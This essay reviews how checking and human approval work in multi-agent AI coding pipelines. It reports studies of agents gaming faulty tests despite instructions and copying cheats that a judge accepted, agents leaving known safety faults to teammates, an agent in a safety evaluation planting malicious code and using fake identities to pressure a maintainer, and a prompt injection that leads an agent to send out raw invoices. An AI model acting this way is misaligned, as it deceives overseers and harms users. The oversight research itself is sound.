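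The paper reports that retries used 38.6% of all the credits customers spent in the 392 sessions. This added about 63% to the credits spent on first attempts. Of these sessions, the 109 that needed six or more extra attempts accounted for 68% of the credits spent on retries.

The researchers also argue that their critics fail in different ways. They multiply the share of sessions with errors by the share that got past each layer of critics, as one would if the layers erred independently. The result is 7.8%, close to the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. But all the numbers come from the same sessions:

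(392 ÷ 522) × (48 ÷ 392) × (41 ÷ 48) = 41 ÷ 522

The intermediate figures cancel out, so the two percentages match except for rounding. They would match however strongly the critics' mistakes were correlated, so the match is not evidence that the mistakes are independent.

On one accounting task, a single agent found the right answer in 6 of 10 trials and the full system in 18 of 20. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify five correct answers, it abandoned three of them. These samples are too small to rule out chance, and the researchers describe the single-agent trials as illustrative. The systems also differed in much more than the veto; for instance, the critics ran on models from different suppliers than the agents that wrote the code.

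### Separate roles within one model

If the planner, executor and judge all run the same model, the separation between them may be only formal, because all three could make the same mistakes. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), which describes a system for developing economic theory, argues that agents with a shared model are still separated by their roles, the actions open to them and their place in the sequence of work. The system's agents never message each other directly. They write to a shared workspace, which a person can inspect and edit before the next agent starts.

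The effect of this separation depends on what enforces it. A role in a prompt is only an instruction, although it can change what an agent does. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), a planner, an executor and a reviewer worked on mathematics problems with and without role descriptions. The planner and executor did the same calculations when they had no role descriptions, but with them the planner wrote a plan and the executor did the calculations.

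The researchers measured how much the two agents duplicated each other's work by comparing the numbers in their messages. They took the share of all the numbers that appeared in both messages, then subtracted the overlap between messages about unrelated problems. The remaining overlap was 0.15 to 0.17 with roles and 0.43 to 0.68 without them. The division of labour depended on a single instruction telling the planner not to give an answer. Removing the roles changed the reviewer's behaviour less than the planner's. This is good evidence that roles can stop agents from duplicating work, but it doesn't show that a reviewer with a role catches more errors.

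*TeamBench* (2026), a test of how well agents work together, enforces each agent's role with software, so an agent can't step outside its role even if it ignores its instructions. Each agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment with only the files and tools it needs. The planner reads the full requirements but can't edit or run code. The executor can do both, but receives only a brief from the planner. The verifier reads the full requirements and the executor's evidence, which it can't alter, and gives the verdict.

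Such limits can help even if every agent runs the same model. Anthropic's classifier caught more overeager actions when it could not read the agent's messages, with the same model in both conditions. A verifier that has the original request can also catch mistakes in the brief given to the executor.

The objection is right about faults that the model doesn't recognise as faults, since a copy will tend to overlook them too, whatever its role and permissions. A different model has a better chance of catching them, though correlated errors limit the benefit. Companies can also end up using the same model for both roles by accident. Claude Code's classifier normally runs on Sonnet 5, but if a company's policy excludes that model, the classifier usually falls back to the one the agent is using.

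## How checking weakens in teams of agents

Suppose both of the online shop's subagents do their parts correctly. One records failed login attempts and the other writes the message for locked-out customers, but each assumes the other will make the login page refuse a locked account. A judge that reviews the parts separately finds nothing wrong with either. Entering a sixth wrong password would immediately reveal the gap, but no agent's task includes that test.

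### The MAST taxonomy

The best-known classification of multi-agent failures is MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six experts read 150 traces from five open-source systems and noted what went wrong, without using a predefined list of failures. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) reached 0.88 out of 1 in the final rounds.

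OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. In a comparison with the experts, o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its labels were correct. The percentages below are shares of all labelled failures, so they add up to about 100%.

| Group | Failure modes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) | 44.2% |
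| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) | 32.3% |
| Verification | Wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

One failure in the verification group is stopping too early, when an agent ends the work before the team has met its objectives or exchanged the information it needs. A check can also be missing or incomplete, when nobody examines some part of the result, or wrong, when an agent examines the result but does not validate it properly. For example, a system called ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review, but nobody had tested it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable.

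Many of the verifiers checked only whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, despite being prompted to verify it thoroughly. When Cemri and colleagues added a check of the overall objective to ChatDev, its success on 30 programming tasks improved by 15.6% with the same model. Better checking could prevent more than the 23.5% of failures in this group, because a good judge would also catch some failures from the other two groups, such as disobeying the task.

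Most of the MAST traces came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and similar models, and newer systems can fail differently. In newer systems where an agent can consult a stronger model, *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) found that the main errors were wrong checks and ignored input. Ignored input was rare in the MAST traces. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) proposed 65 types of failure, and 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub belonged to types with no MAST equivalent, though MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

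*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that MAST covers only observable failures and so leaves out those that produce no crash, error or failed task, such as a security hole in code that passes its tests. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which covers agents with private information, includes a failure mode called "detection without consequence", in which noticing a problem changes nothing.

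### Diffusion of responsibility

In psychology, diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models to test whether the same thing happens in teams of agents.

In the main task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. So the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In a second task, they built a news recommender that had to balance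 page views against misinformation.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message each other. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. They also ran the single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, to check that a change to the team did more than remind agents to care about safety.

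On the sepsis task, the Claude Mythos Preview team's catch rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or from a test of the team on a different task.

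To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole system on real data, seen that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix the problem. The model had to support each positive finding with a quotation. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that saw the problem said another agent should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it.

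Across all five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24.1 points higher for single agents than for teams. Controlling for testing reduced the gap to 18.4 points, adding discovery reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempts at a fix reduced it to 3.9, so the three behaviours together account for 84% of it. This is good evidence of diffusion of responsibility, but it isn't proof, because the researchers assigned the team structures but only observed the behaviours. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

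Adding agents can make testing less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single agent tests the finished system 90% of the time, while each agent in a team of nine tests it only 10% of the time because it expects another agent to do it. If the nine decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tests the system is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

### Why a safety lead helped more than discussion or review

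Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team. The table shows, in percentage points, how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team did.

| Arrangement | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +59.5 | +35.7 | +34.8 |
| Team with group chat | +54.2 | +15.9 | −2.8 |
| Team with safety document | +53.5 | +15.8 | +7.3 |
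| Team with safety lead | +78.9 | +23.1 | +37.6 |
| Team with lead and document | +84.2 | +29.0 | +36.1 |

Group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview but didn't help Opus 4.6. An agent that reports a problem in a chat still depends on somebody to fix it.

The researchers also tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. In each case, a coder could not finish a module until the reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The researchers did not analyse why, but one likely reason is that each review still covered one module, so a reviewer could approve it and leave the whole system to others. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either.

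The safety lead was one of the eight coders, but was also responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. The lead could not assume that someone else would test the system, and could fix a fault without asking the coder who made it. Teams with a lead more often tested the system and found and fixed problems, which accounted for 76% of their improvement.

The manager wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing the work, and every coder received a copy. The document had almost no effect on testing or discovery, so it probably worked instead by making the coders more cautious in their own modules. On its own, it gave inconsistent results, but a lead and a document together worked most reliably.

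These results have limits. On the recommender, the lead alone raised the safety score by only 1.5 points on average, and the lead and document together by 8.5, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. Extra caution caught more sepsis cases but also meant treating more patients. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. An independent ethics lead helped there too, but the gap between teams and single agents was clear mainly for Opus 4.1. All the models came from Anthropic.

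### How an accepted cheat spreads

A judge's mistake can also change how other agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. Reward hacking here means cheating to pass an automated check.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. One way to cheat was to write code that returned the test's wrong answer for that input.

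Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software marked submissions that passed the visible tests as accepted and the rest as rejected, so it accepted the cheats and rejected the correct solutions.

The OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, it cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, but only 4% of the time when the record contained only honest work. Other OpenAI models also cheated more often when the record contained one accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

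A lenient verdict therefore lets one piece of bad work through, and every agent that sees the verdict learns what the system will accept. Some agents cheated without seeing an example. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels to separate the effect of the verdict from that of the code. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheating agent, 68% still copied it. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. The verdict affects whether agents copy a cheat, but so does the code, which shows them how to pass a test that every honest solution fails.

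This limits what a stricter judge can do. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. The reviewer would probably have stopped most of their work too, so a strict judge can still protect the final product. But every additional cheat gives the judge another chance to miss one. If a judge misses 20% of cheats, an average of 1.4 get through when 7 of 100 agents cheat, and about 19 get through when 94 do.

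Warnings from honest teammates helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. Starting with a fresh context also helped. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The rate was 32% for agents that had seen an empty record.

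Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Without warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Most of these experiments used one model, and all used programming problems with a faulty test that no agent could pass honestly. The rates in ordinary work may be much lower. But agents have also used each other's behaviour as an excuse outside these experiments. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, one agent in the attack on Hugging Face reasoned that it should continue because its peers were taking part.

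### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated, then showed their code to other models as examples. Given ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 0.4%. Vaid found roughly the opposite ranking, with the Claude model the honest one, so a company can't assume that one supplier's models won't cheat. GPT-5.5 cheated more, in about a quarter of cases, when its first attempt failed and it could try again with feedback.

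Hu and colleagues also worked out when a small amount of cheating will grow. Suppose each agent sees *k* accepted solutions, and a small share *x* of them are cheats. The chance that an agent sees a cheat is about *kx*. If it copies a single cheat with probability *θ*₁, and agents that see no cheats succeed honestly with probability *u*₀, the ratio of new cheats to honest solutions is about *kxθ*₁ ÷ *u*₀. The share of cheats therefore changes in each round by a factor of:

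*R* = *kθ*₁ ÷ *u*₀

Cheating grows if *R* is above 1 and declines if it is below 1. For example, if agents see five solutions and copy a cheat 10% of the time, *R* is 0.63 when 80% of honest attempts succeed, but 1.67 when 30% do. Cheating therefore spreads more easily on hard tasks, where fewer of the solutions agents see are honest.

A judge can reverse this growth if agents see only the work it accepts. A judge that misses a share *m* of cheats and blocks a share *f* of honest work multiplies *R* by *m* ÷ (1 − *f*). If *m* is 20% and *f* is 5%, *R* falls from 1.67 to 0.35. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record may therefore matter as much as making the judge stricter. But this is a simplified model, and Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats stops them from spreading.

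### Do more reviewers make a team safer?

There is some evidence that adding verifiers reduces failures. Cemri and colleagues found fewer failures overall in systems with explicit verifiers. Hu and colleagues added verifiers to a team of a planner and a coder, and each one reduced the number of cheats the team delivered, though the verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions. If every item must pass every check, adding a reviewer can't increase the share of bad items that all the reviewers miss, as long as everyone else works as before.

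In a team, executors may test less because they expect a reviewer to do it, and reviewers may rely on one another. Hu and colleagues found that most verifiers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the automated tests. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), Shehata and Li told models that simulated auditors supported a wrong answer. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. The auditors were wrong by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often reviewers mislead one another in practice. But it is a good reason to have reviewers reach their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

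Even when models judge separately, each extra verdict adds less evidence than an independent one would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so no voting rule could have corrected those errors.

Making agents more suspicious also has drawbacks. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), teams of four agents cooked soup in a video game while one agent secretly followed disruptive instructions. Teammates blamed the right agent in 88% to 97% of games, depending on the type of disruption, but often failed to recover. Prompting them to identify who was causing problems helped against the most harmful type, but reduced output by 37.5% in teams with no disruptive agent. The game ran in real time, so the loss may be smaller in work that can pause for a check.

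An additional reviewer's task therefore matters more than the number of reviewers. If the online shop can add one more agent, a third reading of the same diff will probably help little. The shop would do better to have that agent type six wrong passwords into the finished login page, and to give it permission to fix either subagent's code.

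## Human approval of individual actions

In many pipelines, a person still has to approve some of what the agents do. In the online shop, a colleague signs off each finished change. A coding agent may also ask for permission before it runs a command or edits a file, sometimes hundreds of times in one session. Either way, the person answers a long series of similar requests, nearly all of them harmless, and tends to pay less attention as the series goes on.

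### Why attention declines

Several overlapping terms describe this problem. Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs, such as a dialog box that has never mattered. When people then stop paying close attention to what they approve, Anthropic calls it approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines automation bias as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Sending fewer prompts might relieve fatigue, but automation bias can affect even a person's first decision of the day.

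Rare faults make detection harder even for an approver who stays alert. In the shop, about one in 44 changes that reach the colleague is faulty, so the odds are about 43 to 1 against a fault in any given change. Suppose the colleague notices an unexplained edit to the login code, and such edits are ten times as common in faulty changes as in good ones. The odds of a fault are then:

(1 ÷ 43) × 10 ≈ 0.23, or a probability of about 19%

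The edit is harmless about four times out of five. If no judge had filtered the changes, one in ten would be faulty, and the same edit would mean a 53% chance of a fault. A sensible approver will therefore investigate less readily when a good judge has already filtered the changes, and will approve some faults they would otherwise have caught.

The colleague also finds few faults for the time spent reading. If it takes ten minutes to read a change properly, the colleague reads for more than seven hours for each fault present, and for nearly 15 hours for each fault caught if they catch half. Adding the second, independent judge from the earlier example leaves 4 faults in 816 changes, which raises the reading time per fault present to 34 hours. A missed fault has no immediate effect, so the approval looks as sound as all the others. Passi and Singh likewise argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*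 that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem among operators who monitor automated factories and aircraft. It cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A permission prompt has a similar weakness, because the user can't overlook it but can click "approve" without reading it.

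Alertness can also fade quickly after a failure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 Python programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied checks missed. The programmers knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

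The programmers fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and across the whole experiment the programmers did no better after an obvious failure than before one. The result is therefore only a hint that an obvious failure makes programmers more attentive for a short time.

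Tests that pass can mislead experienced developers too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that some developers deal with how hard it is to review agents' code by treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

The largest direct comparison of human and automated approval comes from a 2026 coding study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

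The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also published how many commands only one of them stopped, so the number that both stopped and the number that neither stopped can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
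| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command has to pass both checks, adding the classifier to the human cuts the miss rate from 86.4% to 10.4%, while adding the human to the classifier cuts it only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The human adds little mainly because the testers caught only 13.6% of the commands overall. They caught an even smaller share of the classifier's misses (6 of 116), perhaps because those commands looked less dangerous. But even if they had caught 13.6% of those misses, the joint miss rate would have been 9.5%.

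Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. Testers also missed about 83% of the commands before a long session could have tired them, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure.

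The setting may explain some of the rest. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no projects of their own to lose. A developer might approve deleting a test folder without a thought but refuse to delete a year of their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

Anthropic makes the classifier, and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. The company didn't report how many harmless commands the people or the classifier blocked in the study, and a check that blocks everything would catch all 1,053. But the classifier's false alarm rate was 0.4% in the March tests, so it probably didn't get its result by blocking indiscriminately. The comparison is good evidence that the classifier catches far more of the flagrantly dangerous commands than people do when they click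 through prompts. It doesn't measure how many subtle faults the shop's colleague would miss when reading a finished change.

Anthropic's data from real use provide weaker evidence in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

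Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them, and that in 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically. Without a classifier, these users would probably have no check on the agent's actions.

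Frequent approval is not a reliable sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. One practitioner refused several requests, then watched the agent try another route and did not know whether it still respected the limit they had set. Refusing may seem pointless if the agent finds another way to do the same thing.

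### Prompts that leave out the danger

An attentive person can also approve a harmful action because the prompt doesn't contain evidence of the harm. In 31 of the reports about agents and files, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

In other cases, the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A prompt injection leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the filename is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instruction.

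The researchers showed 80 volunteers requests of this kind, along with some that were obviously unsafe. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, with one of four types of prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
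| Those details, the user's instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts. Organising them better may also have helped, but the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Better prompts also took at least twice as long to answer as the short description. A developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and so would have more reason to switch them off. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

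Asking people to approve fewer actions could give them more attention for each, but the evidence for this approach is mixed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

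A second group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and received about 11 prompts instead of 18. Although they saw fewer prompts, they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group, which was asked about every action. But a day with 18 actions may be too short to cause much fatigue, and the second group never had to decide about the categories it had banned. Some of the excessive actions were also welcome. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, so the first group's 60% rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangers people noticed.

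In a third group, a model handled eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven excessive ones. People still approved 46% of the excessive actions. The prompts included no recommendation and didn't label any action as excessive.

The 10.4% miss rate in Anthropic's study is based on the assumption that either the human or the classifier can stop a command. If the human can overrule the classifier, the human can also allow harmful commands that it caught. Auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the human takes over when the classifier has been blocking actions most often.

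With ordinary prompts, people stopped 45% of unsafe requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where half of all requests were unsafe, and 60% in Yan's, where seven of 18 were. In Anthropic's experiment, which had only one unsafe request per session, they stopped 13.6%. These results are consistent with people stopping a smaller share of unsafe requests when such requests are rare, but the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and definitions of "unsafe".

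### Where people do better

People do sometimes stop serious harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity evaluation when one of the agents tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. The agent created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

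Unlike a user who clicks through prompts, the maintainer was judging a stranger's code for a project they looked after, and had time to investigate. But one success doesn't establish a detection rate, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The incident also exposes a weakness in human approval, since the agent tried to deceive the maintainer into accepting its code.

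Experts can also correct a machine's mistakes, though incompletely. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The teachers had a list of which answers were right. The researchers told half of them that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI system had.

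When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased that distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference.

The experiment is evidence of automation bias, but also of its limits. When the AI's mark was too harsh, the teachers removed about half of the error. They deferred more to AI only when it was strict, apparently because they took strictness as a sign of competence. In a pipeline, this would make people more likely to leave good work rejected than to approve faulty work. It is still worrying that the teachers left so much of the error in place when they had the correct answers in front of them and only one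 exercise to mark. The initial mark may also have influenced them, regardless of who gave it.

Users seem to be more critical of plans than of single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they at least don't approve plans by reflex. Users are also well placed to judge whether a plan is what they wanted, while judging a shell command may require technical knowledge and knowledge of several earlier steps that the permission prompt doesn't show.

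But a rejection rate doesn't measure how many faults people catch. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want to add a detail, and plans may be unsuitable more often than commands are harmful. If 97% of commands are safe, even a perfect approver would reject only 3%. To find out whether people judge plans better, researchers would have to plant faults in both, then count how many of the faults people catch and how many good plans and commands they reject.

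Reviewing the plan would still help the online shop, where nobody currently does so. If the plan says "lock the account after five wrong passwords per hour", the developer can see at once that "per hour" is wrong and could correct it before it affects every later step. Reviewing the plan would not reveal that a subagent later stored the counter in the visitor's browser, because the agent may depart from the plan or fill in details the plan leaves open. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers nevertheless treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do.

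### How approvers lose the skill to judge

A person who only approves work gets less practice at doing it. Bainbridge described how this affects plant operators. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is seldom needed. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

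The problem may get worse over time. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The shop's colleague has built login pages, so they might notice that the counter is in the wrong place. Someone who joins after agents have taken over that work may never learn to recognise the mistake.

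Skill at the underlying task seems to matter. In the experiment with hidden faults, beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, and the experiment compared people with different skill levels rather than following anyone as their skills declined.

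Mitchell and colleagues go further and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on studies of skill loss among people who use AI, developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and early research on brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence is suggestive but mostly indirect. Writing an essay with AI is different from approving an agent's actions, and the developers' accounts don't measure whether they catch fewer faults than they used to.

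The paper also describes the risk of a feedback loop, though it has no experiment that demonstrates one. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce more of them, which would make careful review even harder. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is treated as a sign that the work was good.

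One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a sequence of actions while it is still under way. The hidden-fault experiment partly supports both views. Familiarity with agents didn't help the programmers, but their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. People may well adapt if they find out what they missed, but approvers in ordinary work seldom find out.

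Another objection is that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that regulations require oversight now. Anthropic's study does support a narrower version of the objection, because a classifier already does much better than a person at judging single commands. A company could reasonably let software handle those decisions and have people review plans, unusual requests and actions that are hard to reverse.

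Those people would still need to stay in practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that approvers regularly do the underlying work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. In the online shop, the colleague could occasionally write a login change from scratch. This practice would use some of the time that the agents saved. Bainbridge observed that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely have to step in.

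## Approving a decision that has already been made

Approval is nominal when a rule requires it but it has no realistic chance of changing the outcome. Approval fatigue can make approval nominal. A pipeline can also settle the decision before the request reaches anyone, and then even an alert and skilled approver may have no effect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that exchanges between planners, executors and evaluators can obscure critical information before a person sees any output.

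### How the pipeline settles the matter

In the online shop, the problem begins with the plan. The developer asked for accounts to lock after five wrong passwords, but didn't say how a locked-out customer gets back in. The lock could expire after half an hour, the shop could email a link, or the customer could have to phone support. The orchestrator chooses the phone call, and every later step builds on that choice. The colleague who approves the change sees only code for the phone call. They may think of the emailed link, but they can't tell from the diff whether the orchestrator rejected that option for a good reason or never considered it.

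People are also drawn to options that a machine suggests, whether or not those options are good. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants moved towards treatment plans that an AI system had mentioned, and the size of the shift did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. However, they chose treatments adjacent to a recommended one less often when the advice was good and somewhat more often when it was poor. People may therefore correct some bad advice if they can see the alternatives.

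Next, the subagents discard evidence. Suppose one of them searches the shop's code for where customers log in. It finds the website's login page and a separate login route for the phone app, but reports only the page because its instructions mention only the page. The executor adds the lock to the website, but an attacker can keep guessing passwords through the app. The diff contains no hint of the app. If the software hasn't deleted the subagent's trace, the colleague could find the second route there, but would need a reason to look.

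The judge then reduces its findings to a pass. If the colleague receives only "ready to approve", they can't tell whether the judge had doubts or was unable to run part of the code. A verdict can also affect how people work before they have examined anything. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a worklist that showed radiologists the AI's "normal" predictions before they opened the images. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI-supported viewer and the rest in other software, partly because this made it easier to work with colleagues who didn't use that viewer.

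The summary's one recommendation is to merge. After reading it, the colleague can still study the diff, but can no longer find out what they would have thought of it without the summary.

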